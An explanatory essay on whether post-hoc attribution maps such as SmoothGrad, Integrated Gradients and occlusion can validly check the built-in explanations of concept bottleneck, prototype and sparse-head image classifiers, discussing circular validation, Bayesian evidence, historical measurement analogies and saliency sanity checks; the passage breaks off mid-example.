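# Checking interpretable-by-design models with post-hoc attribution: the circularity problem and what would resolve it

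## What does "interpretable by design" promise, and what does an attribution map show?

Interpretability research studies how to explain machine-learning models in terms that people can understand. This is hard for neural networks, which turn an input (such as a photograph) into an output (such as the name of a bird species) using millions of numerical weights learned in training. A person who inspects these weights will not find the reason for a decision in them. Some researchers constrain the architecture so that part of the computation is readable, and call the resulting model *interpretable by design*. The concepts, stored examples or weights given as the reasons for such a model's output are its *built-in explanation*. Other researchers leave the network unchanged and, after training, apply a *post-hoc attribution method*, which scores each input feature by its share in the output. The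 scores laid over the input form an *attribution map*, or saliency map, which is typically a picture with the high-scoring pixels highlighted.

A researcher can use an attribution map to check a model's built-in explanation. Suppose a bird classifier gives "yellow wing" as a reason for its prediction, but the map shows that the pixels that raised the yellow-wing score are scattered over the whole bird. It is hard to tell whether the classifier or the map is at fault without knowing what each kind of explanation is meant to show.

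Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe two rival schools. One holds that people can explain only models designed to be explained. The other, the post-hoc school, holds that people can also explain ordinary "black-box" networks, though it may be very difficult, and that design constraints make models less widely usable. Industry has mostly sided with the post-hoc school because companies start with an off-the-shelf, general-purpose model and think about explanations later. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, argue for building interpretability into the model because post-hoc methods come with little guarantee that their output reflects how the model works.

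### Faithful and plausible explanations

That complaint is about *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, and an explanation can have either quality without the other. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) recall a classifier, reported by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, that separated huskies from wolves by relying on snow in the background, because snow was more common in the training photographs of one animal. A faithful map of that classifier highlights the snow and looks wrong to anyone who expected a muzzle or ears, while a map that highlighted the muzzle would look right but misrepresent what the classifier used. Madsen and colleagues worry most about the second kind of map, because a convincing error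 gives people unwarranted confidence in the model.

Plausibility is much easier to judge than faithfulness, and researchers have often judged it because they had nothing better. When Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) compared their attribution method with earlier ones in *SmoothGrad*, they had no ground truth, so they inspected maps for 200 images and asked, among other things, whether the highlights fell on the object and stayed off the background. The map that highlights the snow would fail that test because it is faithful. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckle in an ordinary map might be noise, or might accurately show that the network relies on scattered pixels.

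### Three architectures with readable parts

The *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The idea dates back at least to 2009, and Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it its present form:

label = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, g is the *concept predictor*, which turns x into a list of concept scores, and f turns those scores into a label. The input affects the label only through the scores. Koh and colleagues built one such model to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays through ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. Another identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs from the CUB collection through 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. In both models g was a deep image network. In the bird model f was a single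 linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species, while in the x-ray model it was a small three-layer network.

There are three ways to train the pair. In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concepts from images while f learns to predict the label from the true concept annotations; the two meet only at test time, when f has to work with g's imperfect predictions. *Sequential* training fits g in the same way and then fits f to the concept scores that g produces. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

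label error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks to zero the concepts drop out and an ordinary network remains; as it grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

The choice of training method affects accuracy. On the birds, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential one and 19.9% for the joint one (with λ at 0.01), against 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. The joint model closes most of the gap because the label error can reshape the concept scores. This also encourages *leakage*, where a concept score carries information beyond the concept itself that helps to predict the label. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes the same trade-off. According to that paper, independent training keeps the concepts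 closest to their human meaning but suffers from the mismatch between true and predicted concepts, and sequential training is the compromise. In the 2020 results, the independent model did slightly worse than the sequential one on the x-rays, as the mismatch would suggest, but not on the birds.

A *prototype network* needs no list of concepts. It classifies an input by how closely parts of it resemble stored parts of training examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet. A convolutional network converts the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, and each of the 49 cells holds a list of between 128 and 512 numbers, called a latent patch. The model also stores prototypes, ten for each species, which are lists of the same length. For each prototype it finds the closest latent patch, at squared distance d², and computes a similarity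 score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

with ε a small constant. The score is large when the patch nearly coincides with the prototype and sinks towards zero as the two move apart. A final linear layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each species.

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet to pull the latent patches of each image towards prototypes of its own species and away from those of other species. They then replace each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a real training image of the same species, so that users can see what it represents. In their example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the model matched the bird's head to a stored woodpecker head with a similarity of 6.499 and its wing to a stored wing with 4.392. These scores were weighted and summed with the rest to give the total for the species. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives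 this kind of explanation in ordinary language: the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like that prototypical sparrow head and its wing bars look like those wing bars. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy stayed within 3.5 percentage points of the same networks without prototypes. Chen and colleagues distinguish their model from post-hoc methods by its faithfulness, since the network uses the similarities to classify rather than having them constructed afterwards.

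The third design changes only the end of a network. A standard image classifier finishes with a linear layer that combines thousands of learned features for every class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the features and replace that layer with a *sparse head*, which uses only a few of them per class. They fit it with the elastic net, a statistical technique that minimises

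prediction error + λ × [(1 − α)/2 × (sum of squared weights) + α × (sum of absolute weights)]

The absolute-value term drives most weights to exactly zero, and raising λ leaves fewer features with nonzero weights. For a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, 20 to 30 features per class were enough, compared with 2,048 in the original layer. The sparse version Wong and colleagues chose for their main tests had an accuracy of 72.2%, down from 74.0%.

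### The two links

All three architectures have a readable layer, made up of concept scores, similarities or selected features. This layer divides the computation into two links, one from the input to the readable layer and one from the readable layer to the output. The promise of interpretability covers one of these links much more fully than the other.

Take an invented concept model that scores one bird species by the rule

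score = 2.0 × yellow wing + 1.5 × black cap − 1.0 × red breast

For one photograph, the concept predictor gives 0.9 for yellow wing, 0.8 for black cap and 0.1 for red breast, so the score is 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 2.9. Anyone can see from this sum that the wing contributed most and that the total would have been 1.1 with the wing score at zero. This explanation of how the readable layer produces the output is exact by construction, because it is the same sum the model computes.

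How much a reader gains from that depends on f. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that a learned mapping from concepts to labels can itself be a black box, and that the usual remedy, a linear layer, may be too simple for the task. In the x-ray model, for example, the grade depends only on the ten clinical scores, but a three-layer network combines them, so there is no short sum to read.

The 0.9 for yellow wing, however, came from a deep image network as opaque as any other, and the sum doesn't show which part of the photograph it came from. Training rewarded the concept predictor for producing a number close to the annotation, regardless of which evidence in the image it used, so nothing guarantees that a unit called "wing colour" depends on the wing.

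The original attribute labels in the bird data were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings in the data, every crow received the label "black wings". All training photographs of a species therefore carry the same 112 labels, even where a branch hides the wing. A network could achieve a low concept error by recognising the species from its beak, or from the habitat behind it, and returning that species' usual attributes. The bird models' average concept error was about 3%. Koh and colleagues take high concept accuracy as a sign that the model's concepts line up with the real ones, but add in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can also score well if the validation set is skewed.

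One of Koh and colleagues' experiments suggests that backgrounds affect the concept scores. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. In training, each species always appeared in one kind of place, and at test time they reshuffled the places. The joint concept model then misclassified 48.2% of the birds, against 62.7% for the standard network, and its concept error was about 7%. They rightly present this as a gain in robustness. But f receives only the concept scores, so any harm the new backgrounds did must have passed through scores with names like "wing colour". The size of the effect is uncertain, since the pasted pictures may be harder to classify than the originals.

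Prototype networks and sparse heads have the same gap. The woodpecker's 6.499 is an exact measure of closeness in the latent space, but the network learned that space, and two patches may lie close together for reasons an ornithologist would not give. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say there is no guarantee that a learned prototype means what the user takes it to mean. The features under a sparse head have no names, so Wong and colleagues work out what each one responds to after training. They use two post-hoc tools, LIME (which fits a simple model around the inputs that activate a feature most) and feature visualisation (which synthesises an input that activates it as strongly as possible). Madsen and colleagues make the general point with attention, which forms a weighted sum over a model's internal representations of words. The weights are readable, but in the older models they discuss,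 a recurrent network has already mixed the words together before the weights apply. They argue that designers often constrain only part of the model, and that readers should not take the promise of interpretability at face value.

Margeloiu and colleagues therefore examine the two links separately. They compute attributions on f to see which concepts matter for a species, and on g to see which pixels matter for a concept. They hope to find that g has *locality*, meaning that a concept prediction depends only on the part of the input where the concept is found. For example, the prediction of a wing concept should depend only on the wing.

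### What the attribution methods compute

In the formulas below, F is the output being studied. It can be a class score, as in most of the original papers, or the score for a single concept, such as yellow wing.

The oldest of these methods is the gradient map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives:

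gradient score of pixel i = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

For a colour image, they keep the largest value across the colour channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. The map shows how strongly F would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.

A tiny change can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although without x the output would have been 0. Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, picks a baseline input x′ to stand for the absence of information, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

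IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. Attributions always sum to this change, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. However, any pixel equal to its baseline value scores zero, so with a black baseline, the pure black pixels of a black cap score zero whatever the network does with them.

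*SmoothGrad*, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, addresses the speckle in gradient maps. They observed that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and proposed to average the map M over n copies of the image with random noise added:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

In the original SmoothGrad experiments, noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well when the maps were judged by eye, and using more than about 50 noisy copies hardly changed them. The original formula averages signed gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, defines SmoothGrad with absolute values instead. It shows that the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any such smoothed model.

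*Layer-wise relevance propagation* uses no derivatives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output value, call it relevance, and pass it back one layer at a time. A neuron k with relevance Rₖ divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

share of input i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

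where aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢₖ the weight of its connection to k. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Bach and colleagues are careful about how little this secures. Many different rules conserve the total, and they construct one that does so and still gives an unrealistic explanation.

*Occlusion* is the simplest of the five. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), wanted to know whether a classifier really located the object or got by on its surroundings. They covered one region of the image after another with a grey square and recorded the output each time:

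occlusion score of a patch = F(x) − F(x with the patch covered)

This works without access to the network's internals, but it requires choosing what replaces the missing pixels.

On the weighted sum of the bird example, these methods return only numbers that are already visible in the formula. The gradient recovers the sizes of the weights, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and signed SmoothGrad recovers them with their signs. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns the contributions 1.8, 1.2 and −0.1, as do relevance propagation and an occlusion test that sets one concept at a time to zero. On the concept predictor, which produced the 0.9, the methods need not agree because they measure different things. One measures the response to an infinitesimal change, another a total along a path from a black image, and another the effect of a grey square that may never have appeared in training. Sarpong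 and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a map has meaning only together with them.

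## When is checking a built-in explanation with an attribution map circular?

In 2023, two research groups compared the heatmaps of prototype networks with attribution maps, and each took a different side as the standard. A heatmap is the picture that shows ProtoPNet's users where the network found a prototype. The software takes the similarity scores between the prototype and each cell of the latent grid, stretches that small grid to the size of the photograph and highlights the highest values. Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, treated these heatmaps as ground truth and graded eight attribution methods by how well they matched. SmoothGrad and occlusion came out best. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, used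 SmoothGrad and a form of relevance propagation to argue that the heatmaps point to the wrong regions. A reader who accepted both results would trust SmoothGrad because it agrees with the heatmaps, and distrust the heatmaps because they disagree with SmoothGrad. (Xu-Darme and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures the change in the score, so their case does not rest on the comparison alone.)

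Amorim and colleagues wanted a standard because attribution methods give different maps and nobody knows what the correct one looks like. They chose ProtoPNet because it produces a heatmap without an external method after training, and because its inventors regard such explanations as more faithful. They therefore relied on the architecture to give faithful explanations, but did not separately test whether it does.

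They trained ordinary convolutional networks and ProtoPNets, in the same three architectures, to classify small images of lymph-node tissue as benign or malignant. The dataset had 327,680 images. They then compared the attribution maps with the heatmaps of four prototypes, using ten measures from research on where people look in a picture, and averaged each method's rank over the ten. In the DenseNet architecture, SmoothGrad's average rank was between 2.2 and 3.1, depending on the prototype, while Deconvolution, an older method that maps a network's activations back to the image, averaged 6.2. The order was less stable in the other architectures. For one prototype of the ResNet152 network, SmoothGrad ranked seventh of the eight methods and the plain gradient map ranked first.

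Even a perfect standard would have been of limited use here, because the attribution maps came from the ordinary networks and the heatmaps from the ProtoPNets. Amorim and colleagues found that the paired networks agreed on 95 to 97% of the test images, but networks can give the same answer using different features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. A second model could mimic it closely using race, which correlates with both. A perfectly faithful map of one network may therefore differ from a perfectly faithful heatmap of its partner. The maps and heatmaps also measured different things, since the attribution maps scored pixels for the network's verdict on the tissue, while each heatmap showed resemblance to a single prototype.

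Amorim and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the ranking, which is that the top methods may have done well partly because of the texture of their maps. ProtoPNet's heatmaps are smooth because the software enlarges them from a coarse grid, and SmoothGrad's maps are less fine-grained than those of other gradient methods.

### What can go wrong in the comparison

The two studies together show *mutual certification*, where each method's credibility depends on the other's. Agreement between a heatmap and an attribution map then shows only that the two are similar, which could be because both are right or because both are blurry.

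A test can avoid that loop and still share an assumption with the thing it tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* takes an example from Allan Franklin and his colleagues, in which an experimenter uses a mercury thermometer to find out whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so the experiment assumes part of its own answer. The experimenter can fix this by calibrating the mercury thermometer against one that works on a different principle, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer.

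A similar problem arises with attribution. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that heatmap explanations generally assume that parts of the input contribute independently. Tests that erase the highest-ranked parts make the same assumption. Suppose a concept predictor outputs 1 for "yellow wing" if it finds yellow on either wing, and the bird in the photograph has yellow on both. Covering either wing alone leaves the output at 1, so an occlusion map gives both wings a score of zero. A deletion test that removes one region at a time will also find that neither matters. But covering both wings drops the output to 0. The map and the test wrongly agree because both assume that the wings contribute independently.

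The remaining fault is *ambiguous blame*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says that nobody can tell from a single odd-looking map whether the model or the map is wrong. The expectation of what the map should highlight may also be wrong. A yellow patch is a wing only because of its position on the body, so a network that identifies wings properly may need to look at the rest of the bird. *Position* (2024), a paper on how to judge explanation methods, adds that some decisions have several equally valid explanations, so a mismatch with one of them proves little.

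Human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one, so their opinion measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also reject comparison with human-provided labels, because these record what the model should do rather than what it does. The 2022 review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* reports a related objection, that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable assesses the model's accuracy and not the explanation's faithfulness. When the model is accurate, even a poor explanation method has a fair chance of highlighting something sensible.

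### How much a doubtful tool can still tell

None of this makes the check worthless. An unreliable instrument still carries information if it gives different readings in different situations, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Call a model *faulty* if its yellow-wing score depends on evidence it should not use, and *sound* otherwise. Call a map *bad* if it is scattered beyond the wing. Then

P(faulty | bad map) = P(bad map | faulty) × P(faulty) / [P(bad map | faulty) × P(faulty) + P(bad map | sound) × P(sound)]

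Suppose a researcher starts undecided, with P(faulty) = 0.5, and a faulty model gives a bad map 90% of the time. How much a bad map should change the researcher's estimate then depends on the tool's false-alarm rate, which is how often a sound model gives a bad map. If that rate is 70%, a bad map raises P(faulty) only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 0.56, and the researcher has learned almost nothing. If the rate is 10%, a bad map raises P(faulty) to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90.

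| Sound models that give a bad map | P(faulty) after a bad map | P(faulty) after a good map |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With a false-alarm rate of 70%, a good map is more informative than a bad one. It halves the probability of a fault, because faulty models rarely produce good maps. This advantage depends on the assumption that a faulty model produces a bad map 90% of the time, and it would be lost if the tool often produced good maps for faulty models.

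Looking at more photographs may not help. If the errors were independent, ten bad maps from the tool with the 70% false-alarm rate would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.93. But a method that scatters its scores on one photograph because of how it handles a certain kind of network will probably do so on the next nine, so ten maps may provide little more evidence than one.

The prior matters just as much. A researcher who trusts the architecture and sets P(faulty) at 0.1 will raise it to only 0.5 after a bad map from the better tool, and to 0.125 after one from the worse tool. Calling the built-in explanation "ground truth" sets the prior at zero. The posterior is then zero whatever the map looks like, and every mismatch counts against the tool. This is why the comparison by Amorim and colleagues could not have found a fault in ProtoPNet.

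The check lacks an independently measured error rate for the attribution maps. This rate must be measured on models whose use of features is known by other means, not on models presumed sound because of their design, since their soundness is in dispute. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes *data ground truth*, the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data, from *model ground truth*, the features a particular model uses. Measuring the error rate requires model ground truth, which is hard to obtain for real datasets. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria can give opposite results for the same explanation, partly because they are based on different views of what the explanation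 implies about the model and which comparisons are relevant to testing it.

### Gravity waves and thermometers

Physicists have faced this problem with instruments that nobody could check against a known answer. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* summarises a case that the sociologist Harry Collins described in his 1980s book *Changing Order*. In 1969 Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, reported that passing gravitational waves were making a large aluminium bar vibrate about seven times a day. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them. To tell whether a detector was good, physicists had to know the correct result, which they could learn only from a good detector. Collins called this the *experimenters' regress*.

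Weber's critics tried to break the circle by calibration. They sent electrostatic pulses into their bars to see whether the apparatus would register them, and eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. Collins replied that calibration assumes that the artificial pulse acts on the bar as a gravitational wave would. One researcher disputed that assumption because the pulse struck one end of the bar, while a wave would act on all of it. Collins concluded that calibration ended the argument by limiting the interpretations scientists were free to make, and that the test alone could not have ended it.

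The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) disputes that conclusion. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs, and they found no signal even when they ran his preferred algorithm on their own recordings. Their apparatus detected pulses of known energy that Weber's analysis missed. Weber also admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. The encyclopedia's reading seems better because, although no single check was conclusive, scientists could carry out each one without first deciding whether detectable gravitational waves were reaching the Earth.

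Early thermometry had a different way out of circularity, which the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes in his 2004 book on the subject. According to *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on the book, thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 degrees because their makers had fixed those points, but when mercury showed 50, alcohol showed 44 and water 26. Finding out which was right required the law linking a liquid's volume to its temperature, but nobody could test that law without already knowing the temperature.

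In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated what the temperature ought to be. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. But the calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature, which John Dalton, among others, rejected. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault used a less demanding test, which required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed it. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer with a crystal tube read 360.5 and one with ordinary glass read 354.0. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that Chang does not count this agreement as final proof, since someone had to judge that it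 was good enough to build on. On Chang's account, such provisional standards let scientists sharpen the concept of temperature, which in turn led to better standards.

Regnault's requirement can't be used to choose between attribution methods, because many of them, including SmoothGrad, are self-consistent enough to meet it but disagree with each other. According to the NYU slides, the air thermometer would not have clearly won if several types of thermometer had passed the test with different readings.

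Even when two methods agree, their agreement may be weak evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that biologists can trust a pattern of dots in a cell if it appears under microscopes that work on different physical principles, because it would be an absurd coincidence if they all produced the same error. Attribution methods are often less independent than those microscopes. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that, in the usual kind of image network, one version of relevance propagation is equivalent to multiplying each pixel by its gradient. A match between the two resulting maps therefore follows from the algebra and doesn't confirm anything about the model.

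The check on a built-in explanation is therefore closer to the gravity-wave dispute than to the thermometers, but calibration is far easier. Weber's critics could not produce a gravitational wave on demand, whereas a machine-learning researcher can build a network with a known mechanism or give a test an explanation that is certainly wrong. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) used wrong explanations to test measures that score explanations of trained networks by how well they reproduce the network's output. A random explanation should score worse than a perfect one, and checking this does not require a disputed theory of what the network is doing. One version of an earlier measure reproduced the network's top answer 9% of the time from the perfect explanation and 97.6% of the time from the fully random one. Another still produced a perfect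 score after Kumar and Ahuja scrambled the importance of every concept.

Collins's objection still applies in a narrower form. An attribution method's error rate, measured on a small network with a known mechanism, applies to a bird classifier only if the method behaves similarly on both, just as the electrostatic pulse was informative only if it resembled a gravitational wave.

### Does an explanation that is the model need a test?

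Some researchers would say the check is unnecessary. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box is a second model that approximates the first. If the match were perfect, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%, and users do not know when to believe it. Inherently interpretable models avoid this problem because "they provide their own explanations", which are faithful to what the model computes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that merging the explanation and the model "eliminates the need for faithfulness checks".

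For some models this is correct. Rudin's example is a set of three rules that predicts re-arrest from a person's age and number of past crimes, about as accurately as a proprietary system with more than 130 inputs. Anyone can follow the rules from input to output, so an attribution map that contradicted them would be wrong. The same holds for the link from concept scores to species in a bottleneck model with a linear final layer. The weights are known, so any discrepancy is the attribution method's error, which makes this link useful for detecting bad methods. It is an easy test, though, and a method that handles a weighted sum perfectly may still fail on a deep network.

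The argument does not cover the link from the image to the concept scores. By Rudin's own standard, a fully faithful explanation would equal the model, and "yellow wing: 0.9" does not equal the deep network that produced it. The score is part of the computation, but its name is only a label the designers gave it. ProtoPNet's heatmap has the same weakness, because the network computes the similarity scores but the software stretches them over the photograph afterwards. Xu-Darme and colleagues observe that the score in one cell may depend on the entire image. So the heatmap that Amorim and colleagues preferred because it needed no external method is itself partly post-hoc. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and the case for skipping the test weakens as the constraints loosen.

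Jacovi and Goldberg answer Rudin: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." They want built-in explanations to face the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc ones. A model made of three written rules doesn't need such tests, because reading the rules is enough to prove the explanation faithful, but a concept predictor does. Testing it raises again the question of whether the tests themselves are reliable. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, since an explanation simplifies the model, and they would rather measure how faithful a method is than pass or fail it.

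Rudin's criticism of saliency maps also limits what they can prove when used as a test. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on one photograph of a dog, because a map shows which parts of an image a network uses, not how it uses them. A map for "yellow wing" that is confined to the wing would be evidence of locality, but it would not show that the concept predictor responds to yellow, since a detector of wing bars could produce the same map.

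More recent work on models with built-in explanations treats faithfulness as measurable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output responds to a stated set of interventions. It also requires that training prepare the model for the altered inputs, since otherwise the output could change merely because those inputs are unfamiliar. By that definition, the yellow-wing score and the attribution map would both have to predict how the model's output responds when someone changes the wing, and neither could serve as ground truth for the other.

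## How far can attribution methods be trusted?

An attribution map can reveal a fault in a network only if the map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a trained network's map for a photograph, replaced the network's weights with random numbers and computed the map again. If the two maps are alike, the method cannot help explain what the trained network does. A good-looking map proves little, because even an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines, can produce one without using the network. Its outline of a bird may coincide with the parts that seem relevant to the species.

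Adebayo and colleagues randomised the networks' weights one block of layers at a time, from the output down to the input, and measured how similar each new map was to the original. Their largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

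The plain gradient map changed substantially under both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map by using gradients to weight the features of the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that produces crisp pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. It failed because its pictures stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. With Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the photograph shows through even when the gradients are random. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out this kind of conflict, in which maps look much the same to a person but differ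 on a similarity measure.

### Objections to the randomisation test

The choice of images may partly explain the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained network highlights that digit. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, so the two maps can agree even if the method describes both networks correctly.

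Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, they joined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the picture from the espresso's group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed. The evidence is a set of example maps, not a measurement, but it undercuts the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but doubt that the test is strong enough to separate the existing methods.

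Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One lies in the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images are, which Adebayo and colleagues had used to compare maps. For maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If a method ignored the network and printed fresh random speckle each time, the covariance would be zero and the factor would be close to zero, which counts as the best possible result. Gradient maps of deep networks contain a lot of speckle, and this helps them to pass.

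The other problem is that the test randomises the network from the output downwards, which leaves much of it intact for most of the test. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong when weights are randomised. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a neuron with random weights, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weak group's contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the strong group at most about 3% of the time. In a ResNet, a common type of image network, "skip connections" also carry signals around each layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet, its scores for the thousand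 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then change little, but the test would give it a lower score for that.

They conclude that the test can only be pass or fail and shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. Their occlusion experiment on 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave nearly the opposite ranking from the test. When they blurred the regions that each method scored highest, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation were much better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients at finding regions that mattered to the output.

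Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, which removes much of the speckle before the comparison. The other does without a similarity measure and calculates how much more disordered the map becomes once the whole network is random:

score = (entropy of the new map − entropy of the original map) / entropy of the original map

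Averaging hurt the gradient methods most. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on the entropy score, which reverses the 2018 advice. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad scored slightly below a purely random map. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so they all pass the simple pass-or-fail version of the test.

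Hedström and colleagues also ran a *meta-evaluation*, a test of the tests. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores after a slight disturbance of the images or weights, and clearly different scores after a severe one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the networks and methods, and the repaired versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74.

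Passing the weight-randomization test is therefore weak evidence that an attribution map is correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier designed for interpretability, reports that the classifier's maps change when its weights are randomized, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That does not follow, because a map of random speckle would change at least as much. The test also does not supply the false-alarm rate needed to check a concept model, because it does not establish what a correct map would look like on ordinary images.

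### From a score to the model's behaviour

Even a map that depends on the model can be hard to read. Take an invented concept predictor that looks at two pixels on a bird's head, with brightness p₁ and p₂ running from 0 for black to 1 for white:

black cap = 1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2

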